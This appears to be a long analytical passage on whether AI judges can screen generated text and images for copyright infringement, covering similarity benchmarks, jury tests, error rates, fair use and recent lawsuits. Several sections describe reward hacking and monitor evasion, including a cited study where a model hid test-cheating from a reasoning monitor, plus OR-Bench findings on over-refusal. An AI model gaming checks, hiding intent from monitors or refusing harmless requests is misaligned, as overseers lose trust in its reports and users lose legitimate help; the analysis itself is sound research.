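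The paper's main experiment doesn't show that PSALM can detect a retelling like output B either, because the outputs that scored high were nearly identical to the originals, and any competent judge would notice that similarity. The researchers trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on translated passages from old Dutch books until it repeated them almost word for word. For one group of passages, the English version's average score rose from 0.18 to 1.00 for style and from 0.21 to 0.99 for content.

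Scharrenberg and Sun then trained the model to forget those passages. Exact copying fell to zero, while style scores fell to about 0.25–0.35 and content scores to about 0.15–0.35. They take this as evidence that some of the authors' style remained after the exact copying stopped. But these scores are not far above the English model's original ones, and the comparison isn't quite fair because the original model received prompts about general themes, while the retrained one received questions that mentioned the books' characters and events.

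### The nearest tests against people

A better test would compare a model's judgments with court rulings in copyright cases, or with copyright lawyers' views of the same pairs of works. Scharrenberg and Sun call validation against human experts the most pressing next step. Researchers have compared simpler algorithms for musical similarity with court decisions, but no comparable test of a current language or vision-language model seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

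The closest study of pictures is *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025), which tested seven models on 1,000 pictures of characters such as Batman and Super Mario. Some pictures showed the character, and others only resembled him. People labeled the pictures, and for 50 ambiguous ones the label followed the majority view of ten people on whether the picture resembled the character. The models caught nearly all the pictures that counted as infringing, but they also flagged many that didn't. Without examples to learn from, Claude 3.5 caught every infringing picture, but only 42–64% of the pictures it flagged were infringing, depending on the character. These percentages nearly match the share of each character's pictures that the paper seems to report as infringing, so Claude was probably flagging almost everything.

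GPT-4o also flagged too many pictures in this test, although within CopyJudge it flagged none of the lawful cartoon pictures. A model's errors therefore depend heavily on the examples it is given, the test pictures and the threshold. Both papers used models that are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested more recent models on a different legal standard, reasonableness. They asked 25 questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of their 500 participants said what amount would be reasonable, and the others said what would be ideal. The researchers also asked 26 models each question 20 times, requesting a reasonable amount without any explanation.

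The models' answers differed statistically from people's but mostly stayed within the human range. They varied less than people's answers did, and sometimes a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The answers tended to favour governments and companies, and were closer to those of participants who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive. It's hard to say how a preference for companies would affect copyright verdicts, because companies appear on both sides of copyright disputes.

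*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) makes a stronger case for model judges. It used models to reproduce the results of several experiments on people, including the finding that people judging negligence care more about social conformity than about costs and benefits. Its explanation is that people make these judgments intuitively, using patterns absorbed over a lifetime, and that models learn from the same human discourse. If this is right, a model might also learn how ordinary readers react to two similar novels. But judging how long a traffic stop should last is much simpler than comparing two novels, and it doesn't require ignoring unprotected material.

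Agreement between models is weaker evidence. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges and three people scored three systems' legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. All six ranked the systems in the same order, but the models' scores agreed with each other far more than the people's did, and the researchers concluded that the models were following a shared pattern of their own. A correct ranking is enough for a developer to choose the least similar of several drafts, but deciding whether to refuse an output also requires knowing what a particular score means.

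### What would count as a correct verdict?

Suppose researchers do run a test against human verdicts. They first have to decide what the right answer is when people disagree. If 60% of jurors would call two books similar, a model that always predicts "similar" will be right about 60% of individual jurors, and no fixed answer can do better. It would be more informative to ask the model for a probability p and score it by the squared difference between p and each juror's answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If a fraction q of jurors say yes, the average penalty is

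q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

With q = 0.6, a model that outputs 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.24, and one that outputs 1 has an average penalty of 0.40. The 0.24 reflects disagreement among jurors, which the model can't remove. Even a perfect prediction of individual opinions wouldn't give the odds of a verdict, because jurors discuss the case before they decide.

Predicting jurors well also means predicting their mistakes. *Music Copyright Project* describes an experiment in which people were much more likely to find two songs substantially similar when musicians played them in a similar style, although the compositions were legally unchanged. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, discusses Jamie Lund's research on the same test and suggests that juries may not deserve the trust the law puts in them. A model that ignored the performance would apply the law correctly where those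 listeners did not, but it would be worse at predicting a lawsuit. The same choice arises with the Miles Davis tattoo, because the jury found no similarity and two appeals judges disagreed.

Jurors also have more information than a model that is given only the two works. Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *Judging Similarity*, point out that courts treat similarity as a simple question of fact, although the inquiry's structure makes it quite complex. The question normally arises only after the plaintiff has proved other parts of the claim. By then, jurors may have heard, for example, that the defendant traced a photograph, and researchers would have to decide whether to include such facts in the model's input.

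### Why decided cases are a poor sample

Most disputes never reach a verdict. When the answer is obvious, the parties usually have good reason to settle or drop the claim, so close cases are probably overrepresented in court. If 900 of 1,000 disputes are clear and 100 are close, a model that correctly judges 99% of the clear ones and 60% of the close ones is about 95% accurate overall. But if 2% of the clear disputes and half of the close ones reach a verdict, the model is only about 70% accurate on those 68 cases.

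A poor score on decided cases could therefore understate how well a model would do on everyday outputs. But a good score wouldn't show how often the model blocks lawful stories, because most of those never lead to a lawsuit. Correcting for this requires knowing which disputes reach court, and there is little evidence about that. Asay wrote in 2022 that there was very little empirical evidence about the similarity test. *Analysing the legal meaning of ‘copying’ through an empirical study* (2025) examines which kinds of case people bring in the United Kingdom, but the mix may differ in the United States, where juries decide some cases.

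A model's training data may also include the outcomes of famous cases. *Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, discusses scholars, lawyers and judges who have asked chatbots to resolve questions of interpretation from actual cases. A chatbot asked to compare "Taurus" with "Stairway to Heaven" may repeat the court's result instead of comparing the songs. Researchers could check for this by giving the model only the titles and asking for the result. They could also use cases decided after the model's training data ended, but there may be too few of those to measure its accuracy.

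A judge's opinion can also reveal the outcome. For *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), legal experts reviewed a test set of 1,128 UK employment claims for language that showed who had won. In copyright, the clue could be subtler, because a judge who rejects a claim will often describe the shared plot in very general terms, as happened in the *Top Gun* case. A model that reads only the judge's description might guess the outcome from how general it is, so researchers would have to give the model the works being compared.

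### Reasons, repetition and disagreement

Despite these problems, model judges have some advantages over juries. The jury in the tattoo case answered yes or no without explaining why. CopyJudge lists the elements it compared and explains its score, and PSALM gives separate verdicts on plot, characters and style. A lawyer who reads these reasons can see whether the model relied on something that copyright doesn't protect.

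CopyJudge's explanations don't always support its scores. It gave two pictures of colourful streets 4 out of 5, although its explanation described a common cultural scene that made infringement less likely. The raters gave the pair 1. CopyJudge also disagreed with the raters about two pictures of the same person, giving them 2 because the pose, clothing and style were different, while the raters gave them 5. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure, but if the description is accurate, a court might well agree with the model, since copyright doesn't protect a person's face.

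Developers can also rerun a model judge under slightly different conditions, which a court can't do with a jury. They can hide the titles, swap the order of the works or ask for a more detailed comparison, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, they can tell that the verdict is unreliable without knowing the right answer.

If a model's verdicts on the same pair of works differ between runs, the developer can report the share of "similar" verdicts as a probability. But 20 runs of one model vary less than 20 jurors would, so many jurors might disagree even if all 20 runs return "similar". To check the probabilities, researchers would need a large panel to judge the same pairs. Among pairs that the model rates at 60%, about 60% of the panel's answers should be "similar".

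Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If several model judges always make the same mistakes, their vote is no better than a single judge's. CopyJudge's three judges are copies of the same model, so their errors probably overlap a lot. Debating each other also encourages them to agree, which hides disagreement that a developer could use to spot close cases. Recording their scores before the debate would preserve that disagreement.

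### Outputs A, B and C before a model judge

Every similarity evaluator in PSALM would probably give Output C, the copied page, a score near 1, and the stock-element evaluator should find plenty of original expression in it. But word matching already catches this output, faster and with less computation.

Output A shares only the novel's premise, so a good judge should filter out the wizard school and the orphan and find little to compare. The main risk is that the judge recognises the premise as Harry Potter's and flags the story anyway, much as the vision-language models flagged pictures that only resembled Batman. A developer could test for this by running many lawful stories about wizard schools through the judge.

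Output B, the retelling with new names and sentences, is where a model judge could improve most on word matching. Suppose PSALM gives it 0 for writing style, 0.3 for narrative voice, 1 for plot, and 0.8 each for characters, scenes and fictional world. PSALM doesn't include a rule for combining the six scores into a decision, so the developer has to choose one. If the developer refuses stories that average above 0.7, it allows B, which averages about 0.62. If the developer refuses any story with a single score of 0.8 or higher, it blocks B, but it also blocks a new story that shares only its narrative voice with a protected novel.

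PSALM compares passages of a few hundred words, and Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge that it can miss similarities spread across a whole book. A developer might have a model summarise B and the novel before comparing them, but the result would then depend on how detailed the summaries were.

It would also depend on which copied events the judge treated as stock elements. A lawyer could challenge each classification, but would have few court decisions about AI retellings to rely on. The closest is probably Judge Stein's preliminary ruling on the summary of *A Game of Thrones*.

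## From a similarity score to a decision to refuse

Even if a model judge could score output B, the retelling with new names and new sentences, exactly as a careful court would, the developer would know only how much of the novel's protected expression B contains, not whether to refuse it. The same amount of copying can be lawful or unlawful depending on the person, place and purpose, and the text of the output seldom shows these.

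### Facts outside the output

Nobody would dispute the similarity of Output C, the copied page, but the system can print it if the developer has a licence from the publisher that allows this. Many licences are narrow. Jeffrey Sedlik, who took the photograph of Miles Davis, sold permission for limited uses of it, according to the Ninth Circuit. He also gave another tattoo artist a retroactive licence and waived the $5,000 fee as a courtesy. A program that checked that artist's tattoo before and after the licence should have produced a different result the second time, even though the picture was the same.

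Whether a work is protected also depends on the date and the country. Agatha Christie published *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* in 1926. Its US copyright lasted 95 years and expired at the end of 2021, but British copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death, and Christie died in 1976. A chatbot can therefore print the first chapter for a reader in New York, but needs permission to print it for a reader in London until 2047. Another year's books become free to copy in the United States every 1 January, so a list of protected works needs updating each year.

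The refusal target started as a score s that depended on a prompt x, an output y and a set R of protected works. It now needs a second condition:

refuse if s(x, y, R) ≥ τ and e(y, R, u, j, t) = 0

Here e is 1 if a licence, an expired copyright or a legal exception covers the output, and 0 otherwise. Its value depends on the user and the user's purpose (u), the country (j) and the date (t). A developer can keep licences and dates in a database, though a complete one would be very hard to build. No database contains the user's purpose, which matters a great deal to the main exception in US law.

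### Fair use and the photographs everyone agreed were similar

That exception is fair use. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) lists the factors courts weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. No factor has a fixed weight, and a defendant can lose on some and still win.

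Kat Von D showed Sedlik's whole photograph in four social media posts. A perfect similarity measure would have given those posts very high scores, but the jury found them fair use. The table shows how a Ninth Circuit panel dealt with each fair use factor in January 2026, and where a program would have to look for the same information.

| Factor | The four posts | Where the information is |
|---|---|---|
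| Purpose and character | The photograph was a portrait, while the posts showed an artist at work. No evidence linked them directly to a profit | Partly in the picture, partly in the tattoo shop's finances |
| Nature of the work | Von D conceded that this weighed against her | In the photograph |
| Amount copied | Von D conceded that this weighed against her | In a comparison of the two pictures |
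| Effect on the market | A buyer was very unlikely to crop a pixelated copy from a post instead of paying for a licence. Sedlik did not show that he had ever licensed the photograph for social media | In the photographer's business records |

The nature of the work and the amount copied, the factors a program could estimate most easily, both pointed towards infringement. The posts were lawful because of the other two factors, which depend largely on facts that can't be found in a picture.

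The panel didn't hold that the posts had to be fair use. It would have ordered a new trial only if no evidence at all supported the jury's finding, so another jury could have reached the opposite result. The panel's ruling on this point was never precedent, and a larger panel is now rehearing the case.

Similar uses can also produce different results. In 2026 a blogger who had illustrated a post with someone else's photograph defeated the photographer's claim. ILN IP Insider's *SokolskyFilm, Fair Use, and Why Context Might Soon Be Everything In Copyright* (2026) treats the decision as a sign that the context of a use is becoming more important. A month earlier, another blogger had failed to establish fair use for a post illustrated in the same way. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Blogger Defeats Photographer’s Copyright Claim* expresses a specialist's uncertainty about how to reconcile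 the two cases. A model trained on both would have to learn what distinguishes them.

The market factor is especially hard to apply to a chatbot. Courts consider both the harm from one copy and what would happen if the use became widespread. A student who gets a page of a novel for an essay does the publisher little harm, but a chatbot that prints any page for anyone who mentions an essay could replace the book. A filter that examines one output at a time can't measure the combined harm, so the developer has to set one policy for all such requests.

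### A million outputs

Suppose the developer has somehow solved these problems, so that every output is either lawful or infringing and a judge classifies 95% of each kind correctly. Suppose also that 0.1% of a million outputs infringe. The judge then examines 1,000 infringing outputs and 999,000 lawful ones:

infringing outputs blocked = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

lawful outputs blocked = 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950

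share of refusals that are correct = 950 ÷ (950 + 49,950) ≈ 1.9%

Only about one refusal in 54 is correct, and 50 infringing outputs still reach users. The 0.1% infringement rate is an assumption, and the real rate depends on what people ask for. But when infringement is rare, even a small error rate on lawful outputs can cause far more wrong refusals than there are infringing outputs.

A test with equal numbers of infringing and lawful items hides this problem, because 95% of the same judge's refusals would be correct. CopyJudge's smaller test was balanced this way, and the system flagged none of the 60 pictures labelled lawful. But a judge that wrongly flags 5% of lawful pictures would still have a 4.6% chance of making no mistakes on 60 of them (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). To show with similar confidence that the false-flag rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need the judge to make no mistakes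 on about 3,000 lawful pictures.

The next table varies the share of lawful outputs that the judge blocks. It still catches 950 of the 1,000 infringing outputs.

| Share of lawful outputs blocked | Lawful outputs blocked | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90.5% |

Catching more infringements hardly helps by comparison. If a judge caught all 1,000 but still blocked 5% of lawful outputs, only 2.0% of its refusals would be correct.

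The developer could also send fewer outputs to the judge. Suppose a quick first check, such as a search for listed characters and long matching passages, picks out 10,000 outputs that include 900 of the 1,000 infringing ones. The judge would then block 855 infringing outputs and 455 lawful ones, so about 65% of refusals would be correct. However, 145 infringing outputs would get through instead of 50. This calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes the judge is just as accurate on the selected outputs. The lawful outputs among them would include many reviews, parodies and discussions of protected works, which are the hardest to tell from infringement.

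### What each mistake costs

A filter that is usually wrong when it refuses may still be worth running. Let F be the cost of a false refusal and M the cost of a missed infringement. In the first example, blocking everything the judge flags is better than releasing it all if

950 × M > 49,950 × F

which means that M must be more than about 53 times F. For a single output that infringes with probability p, refusing is better when the expected cost of releasing it, pM, exceeds the expected cost of refusing it, (1 − p)F. Rearranging gives the threshold:

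p > F ÷ (F + M)

If refusing a lawful output is as bad as missing an infringement, the developer should refuse when the probability of infringement is above 50%. If missing an infringement is 99 times as bad, the developer should refuse when the probability is above 1%.

The developer can't use a similarity score as p, because p is the share of outputs with that score that infringe. A score of 0.8 means only that two works are very alike. The share that infringes will be much lower on a homework site, where many users quote books lawfully, than on a site that sells posters of film characters.

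The cost of a missed infringement also varies. US copyright owners who registered their works in time can choose statutory damages, which run from $750 to $30,000 for each work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Because the amount applies to each work rather than each copy, the first output that infringes a work can be very expensive, while further copies of it add little. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit* reports that an earlier suit over song lyrics covers 499 works. The maximum there would be about $75 million, regardless of how many times the chatbot printed each lyric.

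Users bear most of the harm from false refusals, while the company pays any damages. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to refuse too often, although it may lose customers if it refuses too many requests.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sounded harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too. The benchmark covers subjects such as violence and privacy, but the copyright experiments with CopyShield's monitor and Claude 3.5 showed the same trade-off.

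### Filtering outputs or training the model

A developer can apply the score as a filter on finished outputs or use it to train the model. A filter can use a current list of protected works, a licence database and the user's location. When a copyright expires, the developer deletes the work from the list. A trained model has no such list unless the developer supplies one, so it can keep refusing to quote a novel after the copyright expires, until someone retrains it.

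Unlike a filter, training can teach the model to write something original, and it may protect works that nobody has put in the library. Anyone who downloads the model also gets the effects of that training, but not the filter.

The main danger is that the model may learn to copy in ways the judge misses, because penalising flagged outputs discourages only the copying that the judge detects. Suppose that before training, the model produces 1,000 infringing outputs in a million, and the filter stops the 950 that the judge flags. The developer then trains the model with a penalty for every flagged output, and it ends up producing 400 infringing outputs in a million, none of which the judge flags. The developer would record a fall in flagged outputs from 950 to zero, while the number of infringing outputs reaching users rose from 50 to 400.

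Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI observed a similar effect in programming, reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model that sometimes cheated by making tests pass without solving the task. A second model could often detect the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning, where the first model stated its plans openly. When the researchers also penalised reasoning that the second model flagged, the first model learned to keep cheating without writing its plans down, which made the second model less useful as a detector.

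The result may not carry over directly, because a copyright judge reads finished stories instead of private reasoning. *Copying Is Not Grounding* also found no such effect for copied sentences.

A developer can reduce the risk by keeping a separate judge that never influences training, and by having people check the outputs the filter releases. Random checks would be slow. In the first example, the filter releases 949,100 outputs, 50 of which infringe, so a reader would have to go through about 19,000 to find one. Examining outputs just below the threshold and having testers try to provoke copying would be more efficient.

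A filter can also select for its own mistakes if the system keeps trying until something passes. Suppose a prompt always leads to an infringing picture, and the judge independently misses 5% of them. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The developer therefore needs to limit retries, or change the prompt before trying again.

### Rewriting the output or asking the user

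Rewriting an output may be better than refusing, because a user with a lawful request still gets something useful. If rewriting always removed the infringement and harmed a lawful user only a tenth as much as a refusal, the filter in the first example would be worth running when M exceeded about five times F, instead of 53 times F.

Rewriting doesn't always remove the infringement. If a model replaces the wording of output C until no long passage matches, the result may be a page of output B, with the same events in new sentences. The filter would pass it, but a court might still find infringement. It would be safer to give the user only a short quotation or a general summary and say where to find the book.

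OpenAI has adopted a related approach for dangerous information. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that was still safe, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal, and reported that this improved both safety and helpfulness. The method works only if leaving out detail reduces harm, as it also can in a plot summary.

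The system can get some of the missing facts by asking the user. Someone who requests a page of a novel might explain that they are reviewing it and need two sentences about the hero's childhood. The system can't check this, but asking still helps because an honest answer often narrows the request to an amount that would do little harm even if the user were lying. Asking helps much less when the stated purpose would justify printing the whole book.

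### What developers have agreed to do

A group of music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics in October 2023, and the two sides settled one part of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025). Anthropic made a court-enforceable commitment to keep its existing filters, or "guardrails," and to apply guardrails consistent with them to new language models and products. It may change them as long as the changes do not "materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails."

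The agreement sets out a procedure for complaints but doesn't describe the guardrails or how to measure their efficacy. It contains no threshold, test set or maximum error rate. If the publishers believe that lyrics are getting through, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and reply in detail, either explaining when and how it will fix the problem or stating clearly that it won't. The publishers can also go to the judge.

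This procedure addresses missed infringements but not false refusals. The publishers can complain about any output that reproduces lyrics "in whole or in part", with no exception for a critic who quotes one line. Anthropic may decline to act, but the agreement gives users no way to object that the guardrails block too much. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee denied the publishers a preliminary injunction, on the grounds that money could compensate them for any harm.

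OpenAI based its rules for Sora, its video generator, on permission from copyright owners. When the company launched the Sora app in September 2025, owners who didn't want their characters in users' videos had to opt out. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman said owners would get more detailed control over characters, similar to the opt-in rule the app already used for people's likenesses. He also warned that some videos would get through that shouldn't.

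An opt-in rule settles whether a character is licensed, but the system still has to judge similarity to recognise that character under another name. The rule can also give owners more control than copyright does. If an owner withholds permission, the system may block a parody that a court would consider fair use.

Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in ways that infringe copyright. They also agree to include a ban on infringing uses in their terms and to give copyright owners a way to complain. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it meets its copyright obligations under the EU's AI Act.

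The words "in an infringing manner" allow lawful quotation, which the lyrics agreement does not mention. They also require an engineer to decide what infringes before implementing the commitment, and the code sets no threshold for that.

### What US law requires

US law imposes no general duty to filter outputs. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court said that a company whose product has substantial lawful uses isn't liable for its users' copying merely because it failed to prevent infringement. But that failure can help show that the company intended to encourage infringement.

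Filtering may still help a developer defend its training as fair use. The US Copyright Office's May 2025 pre-publication report on generative AI training concluded that the amount copied may count less heavily against a developer that effectively limits the output of protected material. But such limits don't guarantee success. Ross Intelligence's legal search tool never showed users Thomson Reuters' headnotes, and the trial judge counted this in Ross's favour but still rejected its fair use defence.

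For a time, a filter could also create legal risk. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) describes an October 2025 ruling in the lyrics case on contributory infringement, which makes a company liable for its part in someone else's copying. Anthropic argued that the publishers hadn't shown it knew of specific infringements by users. Judge Lee let the claim proceed because the publishers alleged that the guardrails analysed prompts and outputs and so alerted Anthropic when Claude produced their lyrics. On that reasoning, monitoring outputs could make a company easier to sue.

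In March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the internet provider Cox, which record companies had sued over customers who pirated music, although two justices did not join the main opinion. Cox had received more than 163,000 infringement notices over two years, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook*. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a provider is now contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing some customers infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one without substantial lawful uses.

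Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* suggests that the decision could affect generative AI services. If it applies to them, a filter's records will no longer be enough to make a developer contributorily liable. A general-purpose chatbot has substantial lawful uses, so a copyright owner would need evidence that its developer had encouraged copying. Developers would then have one less reason not to monitor, but also less pressure to act on the records.

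The comparison with Cox is limited because Cox carried files its customers chose to exchange, while a generative model produces the output itself. If a court decides that the developer made the copy, the claim is for direct infringement, which requires neither knowledge nor intent. The publishers also accuse Anthropic of vicarious infringement, which depends on whether a company profited from infringement it could have stopped. They allege that Anthropic earned money each time a user requested their lyrics. Both sides have asked Judge Lee to decide central issues without a trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* lists a hearing for 21 October 2026, and no ruling seems to have appeared by early December.

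### Midjourney and the question of who makes the picture

The suit that Disney and Universal filed against the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 may test that distinction. The court later combined it with one brought by Warner Bros. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Generative AI*, the studios allege that they first asked Midjourney to adopt technical measures against infringing images, but that the company released newer versions of its service instead. Midjourney replied that its users direct the creation of images and that the studios could have used its takedown procedure.

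After the Cox decision, Midjourney asked the court to narrow the case. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios responded that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. The studios had already complained that Midjourney displays users' pictures of their characters on a public page called Explore. It is debatable whether that amounts to promotion, since a gallery of popular pictures also has an ordinary use.

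The studios also allege that their characters appear when users haven't asked for them. If the studios can prove this, Midjourney will find it harder to argue that users are responsible, and a blocklist of names won't be an adequate safeguard.

Midjourney's overall defence is fair use. It asked how the studios use AI themselves, arguing that this would show what the industry regards as fair. A judge refused the request in mid-June 2026, and Midjourney sought a review. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved a procedure for giving the studios' lawyers all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of Midjourney's models, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The data could show whether the models were trained on particular pictures of Darth Vader or Bart Simpson, but not whether a user's new picture of either character is a parody.

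## What this implies for specifying other norm-laden behaviour

A developer may have to answer many questions in code before any court considers them, such as whether a user's picture of Darth Vader is a parody, whether a chatbot's medical advice is careful enough, and whether a message it drafts would harass its recipient. These are all examples of norm-laden behaviour, meaning conduct whose correctness depends on a social or legal judgment and not on measurable facts alone. The trouble with substantial similarity might be peculiar to copyright, or it might affect every norm of this kind.

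### Rules and standards

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. In copyright, substantial similarity is a standard, and a ban on printing more than 50 consecutive tokens from a listed novel would be a rule.

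Kaplow compared their costs. A rule costs more to write because lawmakers have to work out the details in advance, but a standard costs more each time someone applies it or pays a lawyer to predict how a court will apply it. If writing the rule costs W more, and applying the standard costs d more per case, the rule is cheaper over N cases when

N × d > W

If W is $1 million and d is $50, the rule pays for itself after 20,000 cases. Courts may never hear 20,000 disputes about retold novels, but a popular chatbot can write that many stories in a day. So a developer may have good reason to want a rule even where lawmakers sensibly chose a standard. However, N includes only cases similar enough for one rule to handle, and two novels rarely share the same details.

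Rules need interpretation too. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but its words don't settle whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart later called this feature of general language "open texture". Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in situations they never imagined. Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, replied that even apparently clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. Suppose local patriots want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Although the truck is obviously a vehicle, it is much less clear that the ban should keep it out.

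A program that counts matching tokens avoids open texture because its terms are numbers. But it does so by ignoring purpose, so it treats a critic's quotation and a pirate's copy the same way.

### An argument in four steps

The experience with copyright suggests a general argument about standards:

1. A refusal target needs a fixed function from observable inputs to verdicts.
2. Later judgments partly make a standard's verdicts.
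3. So any fixed function departs from the standard in some contested cases.
4. Optimisation pushes behaviour towards those departures.

Let x be everything the program can observe, and f(x) its verdict. Let v(x, w) be the court's verdict, where w is everything that happens later, such as which judge hears the case, what the lawyers argue and what higher courts decide in the meantime. If v changes with w for some x, no fixed f can always match it. For example, if 60% of the possible later verdicts for that x are "infringing", even the best yes-or-no function is wrong about it 40% of the time.

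### Does the function have to be fixed?

A developer can give the program more information, such as a licence database, but much of the relevant information will still be missing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an article about the company's public description of how its models should behave, acknowledges that a model rarely has information about a user's full situation, what the user will do with the answer, or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

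People could decide the contested cases instead, which would remove the need for a fixed function. If 1% of a million outputs are contested and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the work takes about 208 eight-hour days. A company could afford this for a film studio's posters, but not for every story a chatbot writes, and most users wouldn't wait for a reviewer's decision.

For this argument, a language model is still a fixed function, though one far too complicated for anyone to write down, even when it weighs considerations instead of following a formula. The Model Spec includes what OpenAI calls decision rubrics, which list factors to balance without reducing them to one mechanical rule. For an agent working on someone's computer, the factors include avoiding irreversible actions and keeping actions in proportion to the task. How the model balances them depends on its weights, which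 stay the same until the developer trains it again. If its answers vary from one run to the next, the randomness doesn't track what a court will later decide.

### Do judges make the answer or find it?

Hart thought that when a rule's words don't settle a case, judges have to choose, and their choices partly make the law. Ronald Dworkin disagreed. In an 1889 New York case that he often discussed, a man murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers, but the court refused the claim on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued that the judges had found the answer that best fitted and justified the existing law, rather than inventing the principle they relied on. He thought that even hard cases nearly always have such an answer.

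If Dworkin is right, the verdict on a retold novel exists before anyone sues, and some function could match it. He imagined a judge called Hercules who, with superhuman skill and unlimited time, could find it. Dworkin's view weakens the claim that later judgments make the verdict, but it doesn't help an engineer much. To build the function, she would need to know which account of copyright law is the most convincing morally, and judges sincerely disagree about that. She also couldn't check her program against court decisions alone, since Dworkin allowed that courts can be wrong.

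Dworkin's view explains more easily than Hart's how the jury could have been wrong about the Miles Davis tattoo, as two appeals judges thought it was. On Dworkin's view, there was a right answer for the jury to miss. If the jury's impression partly determines the answer, as the intrinsic test seems to require, it is harder to say what the jurors got wrong.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, took a more practical view in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He argued that a lawyer's business is to predict what courts will do, and that by law he meant those predictions and "nothing more pretentious". This view is appealing to a developer worried about damages. It implies that a program that estimates a 60% chance of losing has captured all the law there is to know, even if the verdict is a surprise.

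Hart objected that judges can't treat the law as a prediction of what courts will decide, because a judge who asks what the law requires isn't trying to predict her own ruling. But a developer is much closer to Holmes's client, who wants to stay out of trouble. The prediction view becomes less stable if courts start to consult the same programs or treat common filtering practice as evidence of what is reasonable, because the developer would then be helping to produce the verdicts that the program predicts.

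So the argument requires only that nobody can reliably compute the verdict in advance, which is a weaker claim than Hart's and could hold even if he is wrong. Earlier sections traced the uncertainty about similarity to which test applies, who applies it and what observers feel. A program would have to handle all of these even if Dworkin is right.

### Updates and stated uncertainty

A developer can revise the function to correct old mistakes whenever courts make a new decision, but each output still appears before any court has ruled on it. If the larger Ninth Circuit panel abolishes the intrinsic test, a developer can change a filter that night, but the filter will already have screened months of outputs under the old test.

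A better way to handle contested cases is to report uncertainty. If 60% of juries would find that a story infringes, a program that gives infringement a probability of 0.6 is correct. Some error is still unavoidable when the program must make a yes-or-no decision, because it has to either release the story or withhold it. But a program that recognises a close case has other options. It can, for example, ask the user about their purpose or send the story to a reviewer.

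### How much harm does optimisation do?

Errors matter less if nobody is searching for them, or if the developer leaves a wide margin. Suppose a score equals the true legal similarity plus a random error, with errors following a normal distribution. The developer sets the limit m standard deviations below the legal line. A user who wants a story as close as possible to a novel then requests n drafts, all of which score just under the limit. If p is the chance that one error is larger than m standard deviations, the chance that at least one draft is over the legal line is

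1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Margin | 1 draft | 100 drafts | 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.1% | 13% | Almost 100% |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 0.3% |

With weak optimisation, even a moderate margin works well, and a very wide one holds up over thousands of attempts. Both results depend on the score's errors being random. A word-matching score is too low for every thorough paraphrase, so a model that learns to paraphrase will pass under almost any margin. The reward gaming described earlier also relied on a consistent error.

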